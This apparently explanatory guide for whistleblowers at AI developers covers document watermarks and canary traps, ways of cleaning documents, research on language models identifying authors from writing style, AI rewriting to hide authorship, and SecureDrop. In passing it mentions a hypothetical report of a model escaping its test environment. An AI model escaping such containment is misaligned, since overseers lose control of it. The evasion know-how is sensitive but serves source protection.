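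Language models could make wording marks easier to produce and harder to spot. A text watermark uses a secret key to steer a model's choice of words. In one common design, the key sorts the possible next words into "green" and "red" at each step, and the watermark makes the model more likely to choose green ones. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains that the signal grows quickly with the length of the text, and that people may paraphrase to weaken it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) covers marking existing text by having a model rephrase it. An employer could in principle rephrase a memo once per employee, using a different key each time.

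This research is mostly about detecting whether a model wrote a text, which is easier than identifying which of 4,000 people received it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports detecting more than 99% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An employer that tried 4,000 keys, one per person, at that rate would get about 40 false matches, so it would need a much stricter test and a longer text.

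If chance alone would make half the words in a 400-word memo green and the watermark makes it 65%, the memo has about 260 green words under the reporter's key instead of 200. That is six standard deviations above chance, a score the other 3,999 keys would almost never produce. If the reporter replaces half the words, the count falls to about 230, or three standard deviations above chance, and about five innocent colleagues would score at least as high. This calculation treats words as independent, which is only approximately true of real watermarks, but it shows why light editing of a long memo may not be enough. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* found that its mark could survive paraphrasing and translation into another language and back when the text was long.

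*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) adds a second, fragile mark that breaks when someone edits the text. An intact mark could in theory prove that a leaked memo is unaltered, but only to someone with the key, in this case the employer.

### Removing the marks

Each way of cleaning a document removes some marks and some of its value as evidence.

| Method | Marks it removes | Marks that can survive | Evidence lost |
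|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping metadata | Author names, device details, coordinates | Printer dots, name overlays, invisible characters, spacing, wording | Dates and authorship that could support the file's authenticity |
| Converting pages to images | Also hidden text, edit history and invisible characters | Printer dots, overlays, spacing, wording | Comments, formulas and links |
| Retyping | Also dots, overlays and spacing | Wording, planted errors, gaps left by cropping | Layout, signatures and any sign that the original exists |
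| Paraphrasing | Most wording marks | Facts that differ between copies, the order of points, some watermarks | Exact quotations |
| Describing the document | Nearly all marks in the document | Planted facts, and knowledge that few people had | The document itself |

Dangerzone, a free program, does the second of these. It opens a file in an isolated part of the computer, turns each page into a picture and builds a new PDF from the pictures. It is meant to protect journalists from malicious files, but the conversion also removes the metadata. It can't detect a canary trap in the wording, and yellow dots on a scanned page may survive the conversion.

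Errata Security suggests turning scans black and white to remove the dots. Readers of the post objected that greyscale is not enough, because faint yellow becomes faint grey, and that every pixel has to be pure black or pure white. According to its documentation, *Deda* "(mostly)" removes tracking data from a scan.

Retyping removes more, and a commenter on the same post recalled that Greenpeace had retyped leaked papers from EU-US trade talks before releasing them. But anyone can type a memo, so readers have to trust Greenpeace's word that an original exists. Retyping also preserves a canary trap if the typist copies the wording exactly.

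Paraphrasing removes the 12 word choices but not a planted fact. If each copy of a test report gives a slightly different failure rate, the exact rate identifies the copy however the sentence is worded. The rate may also be false, which would embarrass the newspaper and help the company deny the rest of the story. Rounding helps, since "about one in five" fits copies that give 19.2%, 19.6% and 20.3%.

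A description of a document may be enough for a regulator that can demand the original from the developer, but a journalist can't demand it and may be unable to publish without seeing the pages.

### What a recipient should do with the original

The Intercept had good reason to check Winner's document, because it did not know who had sent it and the first person it asked wrongly said it was fake. Its editor-in-chief wrote in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that verification always carries some risk of exposing a source, but that the newsroom "should have taken greater precautions".

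Most of the precautions would have taken little effort. A journalist can retype the few sentences that need checking, or read them out over the telephone, and keep the pages, the envelope and the postmark private. An outside expert can look at the original in the newsroom instead of receiving photographs of it. If there is a way to write back, the journalist can also ask the source which details are safe to show. SecureDrop, a system for sending documents to newsrooms, allows such replies, but The Intercept received this document by mail and had no way to reply.

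A retyped extract still gives the company a fair chance to respond. An AI developer could point out a forgery, or ask the newspaper to withhold users' data or instructions for misusing a model, without seeing the creases in the paper. But the developer would learn which document had leaked and could check who had opened or printed it. If only six people had, as in Winner's case, a journalist may do better to confirm the facts through someone else before showing the company the extract.

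The Intercept says it later created a procedure under which an editor, a lawyer and a security specialist work with the journalists on sensitive stories. Its co-founder Laura Poitras wrote in *Open Letter from Laura Poitras* that the lawyer who conducted the earlier, supposedly independent review had also worked on the Winner story. The Intercept maintains that there were two reviews, the first by outside counsel.

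The recipient also has to decide how long to keep the original. In the Perez-Lugones investigation, the FBI searched *Washington Post* journalist Hannah Natanson's home and took her phone, two laptops and a voice recorder. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that the material could identify sources with no connection to the case. If a newsroom destroys an original after retyping it, investigators have less to seize, but the newsroom loses evidence it could use in court if the company sues and calls the document a fabrication.

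## Recognising an author from writing style: the 2026 experiments

A reporter who describes a document in their own words removes nearly all the marks it carried, but stylometry could still link the description to them through their writing habits. Scholars used stylometry on disputed texts decades before language models existed, but in 2026 a general-purpose chatbot could sometimes name an author from a single passage, with no special training and no other samples to compare.

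### What stylometry measures

The habits most useful for identifying an author are often ones the writer doesn't notice. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", appear in texts on every subject, and people use them at different rates. One person joins clauses with a semicolon where another starts a new sentence. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured features such as average word length, the share of words that appear only once, sentence length and punctuation marks. They gave the figures to a language model to help it compare texts.

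Software can also learn what to measure. It converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested an embedding of 768 numbers, each estimating the probability that the text has a particular trait, such as simple language or a negative tone.

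Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012). Their software picked the right blogger about a fifth of the time, compared with once in 100,000 for a random guess. But it needed known posts by every candidate blogger, and someone had to build and train it for the task.

### Matching accounts by what people reveal

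*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the people behind online accounts. It reports precision, the share of identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all targets correctly identified. An investigator who names only one target in every hundred but is always right has 100% precision and 1% recall.

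The first experiment used 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

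The agent did worse with people who had revealed less. It identified nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice in software engineering. It also identified nine of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI that Anthropic had published with some personal details removed. The figure for the scientists is less certain, because the researchers had no answer key and had to judge the matches themselves.

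The second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It had four steps:

1. Extract: a model turns each person's posts into a short profile of their work, education, interests and so on.
2. Search: software converts the profiles into embeddings and finds the 100 accounts most similar to the target.
3. Reason: one model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none of them, and a stronger model checks the pair.
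4. Calibrate: the stronger model gives a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

At 99% precision, an older method adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1%, while the four steps together reached 45.1%. Search without the reasoning step reached only 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the model's reasoning about the candidates.

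Very little of the work in these experiments is stylometry in the strict sense. Lermen and colleagues say their method relies mainly on what people write about, which stylometric research usually tries to exclude. Someone who mentions being a nurse in Leeds and restoring clocks is easy to find, whatever their writing style. The test accounts were also much easier to identify than most, because their owners had publicly linked them to their real names and may never have tried to hide.

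A two-page report about a failed safety test reveals far less about its author's life than years of forum posts, but an employer has fewer people to search and holds a CV for each. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision was 55% with 89,000 candidates and 90% with ten. A reporter who mentions a previous job at a chip company, perhaps to show their expertise, gives the employer a detail to check against its personnel files.

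### Kelsey Piper's 125 words

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished writing into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who had written it. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she recounts that Claude named her from 125 words of a draft column about a foreign political comedy. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

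Piper would naturally write a political column, so the subject may have helped Claude identify her. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay that was 15 years old. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. A friend got the same answer for the column on another computer, so it is unlikely that Claude was reading her account details.

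Others repeated the test with mixed results. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified him from each of three short unpublished passages. One was an email about ventilating a dance hall, and Kaufman writes about dancing, so subject matter may again have helped the models identify him. None of them recognised him from four college application drafts he wrote in 2003. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers also succeeded, but with a passage from his 2019 book, which the model could have seen in training.

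With her friends' permission, Piper tested Claude on passages by those who had published little under their own names. Claude could not identify them, but it did guess other members of the same group of friends, which is a different kind of danger.

### Fifteen thousand private reviews

A few bloggers testing themselves can't show how often this works. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran a much larger test on later models. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 expert reviews of submitted papers. The conference had never published the reviews or named their authors, so no model could have memorised the answers.

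Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time when given one review and no web access, writing samples or list of names. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so 49% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and retested it on 2,000 of the reviews, its accuracy on those reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

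The results depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. In a separate test on Reddit comments, it correctly named the user for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, and for 2% of comments by people with none. This fits what happened to Piper's friends.

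Obscurity may protect people less as models improve. With longer reasoning, Fable 5.2's accuracy in identifying Reddit users it had little knowledge of rose from 8% to 38%. For users it had no knowledge of, accuracy rose from zero to 8%, and only at the highest reasoning setting. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models already trained on them.

The choice of ICML reviewers for the test is uncomfortable for AI developers' staff, because many of the insiders most likely to understand a dangerous experiment are also machine-learning researchers. Anyone who pastes a published report into a chatbot may be able to identify its author if that person is a safety researcher with a dozen papers and a blog, but probably not if they are a contractor who has never published anything.

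Style and subject are hard to separate here too. In one comparison, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords about each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, the rate was 53%. When it had the full text and had to name an author, the rate was 76%. The full text helped, but it adds more detailed content and references to earlier work as well as style. Among public reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

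Someone who has published on how models escape test environments, and then anonymously reports such an escape, may be identifiable from the subject matter, much like a reviewer who cites their own papers. Changing the punctuation would do little to prevent this. A shorter report may help. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

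### What an employer can compare

An employer can give the model samples of each employee's emails and messages, whereas an outsider has to rely on the model already being able to recognise the writer's style. The employer may also have only a few suspects, for instance because it has used access logs to rule out everyone else.

Zhang and Zhang's experiment is probably the closest to this. They gave an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, a set of news articles, half of them by a particular journalist, and asked it to identify that journalist's articles. The agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.67 with ten samples of the journalist's work and 0.83 with 500. Most of the gain came from the first 300 samples. Many office workers send that many messages in a few weeks, though a message is much shorter than an article.

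The task became harder with more people to tell apart. With 500 samples per journalist, the score fell to 0.60 for three journalists and 0.36 for ten. Results from other tests with ten candidates, where random guessing would score 10%, vary widely. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that was right about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs, with one sample per author. Habib and colleagues also supplied one sample per author, but their best small open model was right only 43% of the time and their embedding method 57%. They used just 30 test texts, so a few lucky guesses would change those figures noticeably.

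None of these experiments compared workplace chat with a formal report. People write differently to a colleague than to a regulator, and Kaufman's old essays show that writing habits also change over time. Piper's results suggest that a model can sometimes recognise an author despite a change of genre, but the model had a very large amount of her writing to learn from. OpenAI reportedly has a version of ChatGPT for finding leakers that can search staff email and Slack, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI uses it to compare writing styles.

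### From resemblance to probability

Suppose an employer compares an anonymous report with the messages of an employee called Ana. The analysis finds that the report's style is 20 times likelier if Ana wrote it than if any one of the other suspects did. This sounds damning, but as with Reality Winner's emails to The Intercept, its weight depends on the number of suspects. If there are N of them and all were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Ana is the author is

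20 / (20 + N − 1)

With 12 suspects, this is 20/31, or about 65%. With 4,000, it is 20/4,019, or about 0.5%.

To be 95% sure that Ana wrote the text, an employer with 12 suspects would need a style match that is 209 times more likely if she wrote it than if someone else did. With 4,000 suspects, the match would need to be about 76,000 times more likely. Style matching is therefore a weak way to search a whole company, but it is fairly strong once other evidence has narrowed the list of suspects.

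### When the match is the wrong person

The calculation assumes that the author is one of the suspects. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) separates closed-set tests, in which the author is always on the list, from open-set tests, in which the author may be missing and the method has to detect this. Employers face the open-set case, because the person who made the report may have heard the facts from a colleague, or a journalist may have rewritten the text.

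If the employer thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody outside the 12 wrote the report, the same evidence gives a 55% probability that Ana wrote it, instead of 65%. If somebody outside the list did write it, all 12 people are innocent. If each of them has a one in 20 chance of resembling the report closely enough to attract suspicion, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will.

The ICML experiment shows how an instruction can hide this problem. Desai and colleagues told Fable 5.2 that the reviewer had to be on the public list, but about 16% of the reviews were by people who had kept their names off it. Any listed person the model named for those reviews was the wrong one. A manager who asks a chatbot "Which of these 12 people wrote this?" is likewise telling it that the author must be one of the 12.

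Checking a single suspect avoids the forced choice and is technically easier. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) makes this point about email, where software can learn one sender's habits and flag messages that don't fit. But a report that fits Ana's habits may also fit her deskmate's, and an employer that tests only Ana won't find that out.

Colleagues are especially easy to confuse because they pick up one another's vocabulary. When Claude failed to recognise a friend of Piper's from messages in a private chat channel, it guessed two other people who used the channel, one of them Piper. If "20 times likelier" came from comparing Ana with strangers, the figure might be only four when she is compared with her teammates, and her probability among 12 suspects would then be 27%. The team's jargon also doesn't help identify the author if the employer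 has already used access logs to narrow the list to that team.

Models may wrongly name well-known employees more often than others. The other chatbots misattributed Piper's column to two prominent writers. If the real author has published nothing, a model given no writing samples may name a colleague with a popular blog instead.

The employer cannot rely on the model's confidence either. Desai and colleagues found that when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% on recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time, so it tended to understate its accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence of the models they tested but named only 5% of the ICML reviewers correctly. The 87% figure comes from texts that include many by established writers. Correct answers would be rarer among employees the model has never encountered, so a larger share of its confident answers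 could be wrong.

Asking a model several times helps somewhat in judging which answers are right. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for about a third of the comments. About 77% of those unanimous answers were right, compared with about 31% of answers overall. An employer that treated five identical answers as proof would still have accused the wrong person nearly a quarter of the time.

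A model's explanation can make a weak identification look stronger. Claude justified naming Piper as the author of the film review partly by claiming that effective altruists, members of a charity movement, famously love the film, which Piper doubts. In the ICML test, most of the checkable claims in the explanations were accurate, but a true statement about a person is not necessarily the reason the model named them. A manager who reads a fluent page about Ana's fondness for semicolons cannot tell whether that is why the model named her.

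Somebody could also imitate a colleague on purpose. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only their usernames and the forum, then asked the same model who had written them. Among users whom the model knew and had already recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user 45% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers, but one successful imitation could be enough to mislead an employer that relies on a model.

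An employer could measure some of these risks before accusing anyone. It could add writing by a dozen people who could not have known the facts, as police add volunteers to an identity parade, and see how often the method picks one of them. Style evidence can also help clear people, but an employer that looks only for the best match would miss this. Suppose other evidence made one of five suspects 80% likely to be the reporter. If the report's style was 20 times less likely if that person wrote it than if anyone else did, the probability would fall to about 17%.

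## Rewriting a report with AI to hide its author: what tests found

Someone worried about stylometry can ask an AI model to rewrite their report before they send it. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) measured how much harder this makes it for software to recognise the author. The study looked at people using AI to polish everyday messages, not to hide their identity, but the rewriting is much the same.

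The tests used three collections of text that predate chatbots: posts by 50 bloggers, news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, and emails by 20 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Enron emails are the most like an employer's archive.

Malik and Awan gave two attribution models samples of each person's original writing, then tested them on other messages, which averaged 190 words. One, the surface model, counts short runs of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network built to recognise authors. It computes an average embedding of each person's samples and picks the person whose average is closest to the new message. Malik and Awan then had Qwen2.5, a small AI model, heavily rewrite the test messages for clarity and professionalism, and tested the attribution models on the rewritten versions. The table shows how often the models identified the right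 author.

| Texts | Attribution model | Original | After heavy rewriting | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Surface | 81.0% | 42.5% | 2% |
| Blogs | LUAR | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Enron emails | Surface | 93.8% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Enron emails | LUAR | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| Reuters news | Surface | 91.0% | 81.0% | 4% |
| Reuters news | LUAR | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on the blogs and 52.5 on the Enron emails. But an employer would use whichever model worked best, and the surface model still identified the right author of 65% of the rewritten Enron emails, partly because of signatures and quoted messages. When the researchers deleted these, the surface model's accuracy was 85% before rewriting and about 55% after.

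A match from the surface model is still strong evidence. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the other 19 employees, it picks the true author 55% of the time and any particular innocent colleague about 2.4% of the time. A match is therefore about 23 times as likely if the person picked is the author as if they are innocent, slightly stronger evidence than the 20 to 1 against Ana in the previous section. With 12 equally likely suspects, a match would make that person 68% likely to be the author. The same calculation for LUAR gives a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 and a probability of 29%.

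Correcting only grammar and spelling did little, reducing the surface model's accuracy by 5 points on the blogs and 3.7 on the Enron emails.

### One report or many

An investigator may have several texts by the same anonymous person, such as a report and the answers to a regulator's questions. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once it had eight original posts by each. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling messages does not restore the author's identity, but 50% is ten times the 5% expected from random guessing.

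*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The attacker compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts by the same 250 bloggers. With 16 posts in each set, two earlier rewriting methods left the right blogger among the attacker's top eight guesses 84% and 94% of the time, against about 3% by chance. The paper's own method, which selects the rewrites together so that they have less in common, reduced this to 61%.

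This matters for anyone who already uses AI to write work emails, because their employer can compare those emails with the AI-rewritten report.

### What rewriting leaves in place

Rewriting hardly protected the Reuters journalists from LUAR. Each journalist covered one subject, so the subject still pointed to the author. A safety researcher who works on one kind of test may be identifiable in the same way.

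Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, used anonymous peer reviews to measure style and content separately. Scientists who review papers often have papers of their own under review, and the researchers' program tries to match each review to the reviewer's own paper. They tested it on 298 signed reviews from one platform, after removing the names. A typical review had about 414 candidate papers.

The program compares the review with each paper's title and abstract, and with the authors' replies to their own reviewers. It combines measures of content and style into a ranking. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then reads the top 20 candidates and helps reorder them.

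GPT-6 Luna also rewrote the reviews. Light rewriting corrected grammar and improved clarity. Heavy rewriting completely reworded each review in neutral academic English but kept the same points in the same order.

| Measure | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper ranked first | 34.6% | 22.1% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| Right paper in top ten | 63.4% | 56.7% | 49.7% | 5.3% |
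| Content information (bits) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Style information (bits) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0 |

The bits measure how much one kind of evidence improves on a random guess. If there are N candidates and the evidence gives the right one a probability P, the information is

log₂ N + log₂ P

With 414 candidates, a random guess gives 0 bits, each doubling of P adds one, and certainty gives about 8.7.

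On average, content made the right paper about 2.2 times as probable as it would be under random guessing, and 2.1 times as probable after heavy rewriting. The figure for style fell from 1.35 to 1.13. Heavy rewriting removed about 60% of the style information and 3% of the content information. These figures exclude the language model's contribution, so they understate what the whole program can do.

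Even on heavily rewritten text, the program narrowed about 414 candidates to a list of ten that included the real author half the time. An employer could then check those ten against its access logs.

Rewriting is also an incomplete defence against a chatbot already familiar with the author's work. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it described as very familiar. They also report that rewriting a person's text with AI "only helps partially".

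Removing identifying content is harder than changing the style, because that content is often what makes the text useful. Li and Li (2026) encountered this problem with interview transcripts in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. An AI agent that can search the web can combine several weak clues to identify a person, but researchers need some of the same details to learn anything from the interview.

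### Choosing a rewriting tool

AI models differ in how much they change a text. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three models to "improve" 300 personal stories, then used letter patterns and word length to match each rewrite to its original. The matches were correct for 14.3% of rewrites by GPT-5.4, 1.7% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% by chance. GPT-5.4's rewrites were easier to match because it changed the stories less. The test matched individual texts, which is harder than recognising an author from hundreds of samples, so an employer might still identify the author of a Gemini rewrite despite the low figures.

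Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made their changes about a third smaller, so a reporter who wants to stay anonymous is better off leaving that request out.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, compared different methods of rewriting student forum posts with the same AI model. They measured how high an attacker would rank the true author. Among 6,231 students at one university, the attribution model LUAR scored 70 times better than chance on the original posts. It scored 35 times better than chance after the researchers' own method, which is meant to keep a typical student style, and 21 times better after a plain paraphrase. The plain paraphrase also stayed closer to the original meaning.

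Neither method gave much protection against an attacker that compared subject matter. Among students with similar writing styles, this attacker scored 6.5 times better than chance on the originals and 6.3 times better on the paraphrases.

A more targeted approach is to have a model describe the author's writing habits from five samples and then rewrite the text to suppress them. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten bloggers in *I Am No One*. The attacker's F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.26, compared with 0.37 for a plain paraphrase. With a different small model, the targeted method lowered the score only to 0.49, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

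Zhang and Zhang suggest having a model try to identify the author and explain which features gave them away, so that the writer or another model can change those features. This may help with obvious writing habits if the explanation is right.

Before language models, people could disguise their style by imitating another writer by hand or by using round-trip translation, which turns a text into another language and back. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that translation changes style effectively but can alter the meaning and make the text sound unnatural. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) compares repeated translation to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

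A language model can now imitate another person's writing, but *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that verification methods still detect the imitation. Ma and colleagues warn that their own method might accidentally throw suspicion on someone else, because it makes each person's text more like other people's.

Inserting invisible characters into words to confuse stylometry software is best avoided. Dilworth (2026), in *StegoStylo*, reported that this worked when at least a third of the words contained one, but the test used a single nine-word sentence. An investigator can delete the characters in seconds, and finding them would show that the author was trying to hide something.

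### An investigator who expects rewriting

Most of these results probably overstate how well rewriting hides an author. Malik and Awan trained their attribution models only on original writing, and Wang and Luo kept the settings their program had learned from original reviews. An employer that suspected rewriting could put its staff's messages through several chatbots and train its software on the results, which would be especially easy for an AI developer.

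Wang and Luo's other tests suggest that an attacker who adapted to rewriting might do better. Without its style measures, their program still put the right paper in the top ten for 59.4% of the original reviews. Heavy rewriting barely affects content, so a program that ignored style might exceed the 49.7% they measured on heavily rewritten reviews. The comparison is imperfect because the language model that reordered the candidates was still given the reviewers' original wording. The rewriting test also used a fairly weak model, GPT-6 Luna. On original reviews, replacing it with GPT-6 Astra raised the share of reviews for which the right paper ranked first from 34.6% to 56.4%.

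Khan and colleagues also tested an attacker that had adapted to rewriting. On reviews by nine people, rewriting cut the ordinary attacker's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.21. After retraining on rewritten reviews, the attacker scored 0.35, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

Older tools hid authors less well. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, found that attackers trained on disguised text reduced the tools' effect from 20–30% to 5–10%. Attackers that guessed the wrong tool lost some accuracy but did at least as well as those with no such training, so keeping the choice of tool secret gives a reporter only limited protection.

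### What rewriting does to the evidence

A rewrite can keep the general meaning and still damage a witness's account. In van Nuenen's test, software scored the rewrites 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Yet all three models used fewer words such as "because" and "therefore" and more abstract nouns such as "situation". Phrases like "I saw" also became rarer.

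Suppose an engineer writes, "I saw Tuesday's results, and the manager deleted them because the model had failed." A chatbot might turn this into "The handling of the results raised concerns about transparency." The new sentence leaves out who deleted the results, why, and how the engineer knows.

Small changes can be harder to notice. In an example from Khan and colleagues, an article on "human stupidity" became one on "human behavior patterns". In a technical report, a similar change could turn a failure rate into an error rate, or say only that a model behaved unexpectedly when the original said it escaped its test environment. The reporter has to check every name, number and causal claim against the original.

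Editing the AI's rewrite by hand can bring back the author's style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) had people edit AI-generated text to sound more like themselves, and in some cases this brought the text closer to their unassisted writing, as measured by LUAR. A reporter is therefore safer correcting only factual errors and leaving even awkward sentences as they are.

A rewritten report may also look machine-made, which could lead a journalist or regulator to dismiss it as a fabrication. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on texts in which a model had written or polished a person's ideas. It recognised the prose as AI-written 81% of the time and the ideas as human 99% of the time. A recipient who asked a model about both the prose and the ideas might be reassured that the report's content came from a person.

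In the same study, Opus 5.5 identified the developer behind 98% of texts written entirely by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models. If rewrites are as easy to trace, an investigator could learn which company's chatbot the reporter used and ask that company for its records.

### Who sees the draft

A reporter who uses a hosted chatbot sends a draft in their own words to the provider, which may be their employer and may keep the draft. The OpenAI recorder case showed that prosecutors can use old chatbot requests as evidence.

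A model on a private computer avoids this and may protect the reporter about as well as a hosted one. Malik and Awan's main rewriting model ran locally and has only 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. It reduced LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 points on the blogs and 52.5 on the Enron emails, compared with 58.5 and 53.8 for the hosted model GPT-4o-mini and 60.5 and 52.5 for Gemini Flash. A model this small will probably make more mistakes with technical material, so the reporter has more to check. The model should not run on a work laptop, which the employer may monitor. Dilworth describes a translation program that also works without an internet connection.

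A lawyer or journalist could instead interview the person making the report and write a summary, which would be mostly in the interviewer's style. The interviewer could also ask which details only a few people knew and leave those out, whereas the rewriting tools in these tests were mostly meant to keep the content.

A summary can lose a lot of meaning. Li and colleagues had a model rebuild student posts from bullet-point summaries alone. The rebuilt posts scored 0.79 for similarity to the originals for the university's posts and 0.66 for posts from Stanford online courses, compared with 0.92 and 0.85 for a plain paraphrase. A human summary should preserve more meaning if the reporter can correct it, although a lawyer who has never seen a safety test may need several drafts.

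The summary's author will normally know who the reporter is, which makes the arrangement confidential rather than anonymous. Lawyers generally have a professional duty to keep a client's secrets, while a journalist's protection from court orders depends on where the journalist works. A reporter who doesn't want the lawyer or journalist to keep a sample of their writing can explain the matter aloud while the other person takes notes.

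## SecureDrop: sending documents to a newsroom over Tor

A whistleblower who has dealt with the identifying marks in a document and the wording of a report still has to send both to someone. Reality Winner used the post, so her envelope carried a postmark and The Intercept had no way to write back. SecureDrop is free software that newsrooms run to receive messages and files over Tor. The newsroom doesn't learn the sender's name or internet address, but the two can still write to each other afterwards.

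### From DeadDrop to more than 60 newsrooms

The idea for SecureDrop came from Kevin Poulsen, an editor at *Wired*. Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project* recounts that he wanted journalists to have something like WikiLeaks' submission system, but inside the newsroom and without a middleman. He asked Aaron Swartz, a programmer and information activist, to work on it with him. Myers (2025), one of the project's engineers, says in the talk *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* that Swartz wrote the first code, then called DeadDrop, in 2011. Swartz died in January 2013. That May *The New Yorker* launched the first working version as Strongbox, and in October Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, took over the project and renamed it SecureDrop.

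By mid-2026, Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that over 60 news outlets used SecureDrop, about twice the 2016 figure. Tor Project's *SecureDrop* lists the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and ProPublica among them. The *Times* and the *Post* both cover AI companies closely. In 2022 the project's homepage also listed the technology outlets TechCrunch and The Markup.

### One submission, step by step

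Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to send a newspaper an account of a failed safety test, together with the results file. The engineer first needs the newspaper's SecureDrop address, which is usually on its tips page. That is an ordinary web page, so the employer can record a visit from the office and an internet provider can record one from home. SecureDrop also warns visitors to its documentation that their provider may already have a record of the visit. It is safer to install Tor Browser first and read these pages in it.

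SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* tells sources not to use their employer's network, their employer's hardware or their home connection. For the most sensitive disclosures, it suggests buying a new computer with cash and sitting in an unfamiliar café with their back to the wall. Some of this advice is for sources whose investigators can obtain an internet provider's records. An employer normally can't, so for many sources the rule about work devices matters far more than the rule about home connections. Software on an employer-managed laptop could record what a source types before Tor encrypts it.

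Tor Browser then opens the newspaper's SecureDrop site, whose address ends in ".onion" and works only over Tor. The internet provider can record that the engineer used Tor, when, and roughly how much data went each way, but not which site they visited. The site doesn't receive the engineer's internet address. A fake site could undo these protections, so sources should compare the address on the newspaper's page with the one in Freedom of the Press Foundation's directory, and submit nothing if the two differ.

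On the first visit the site generates a codename of seven words, which serves as both username and password. According to Myers, the words come from a list of about 7,000, so the number of possible codenames is

7,000⁷ ≈ 8 × 10²⁶

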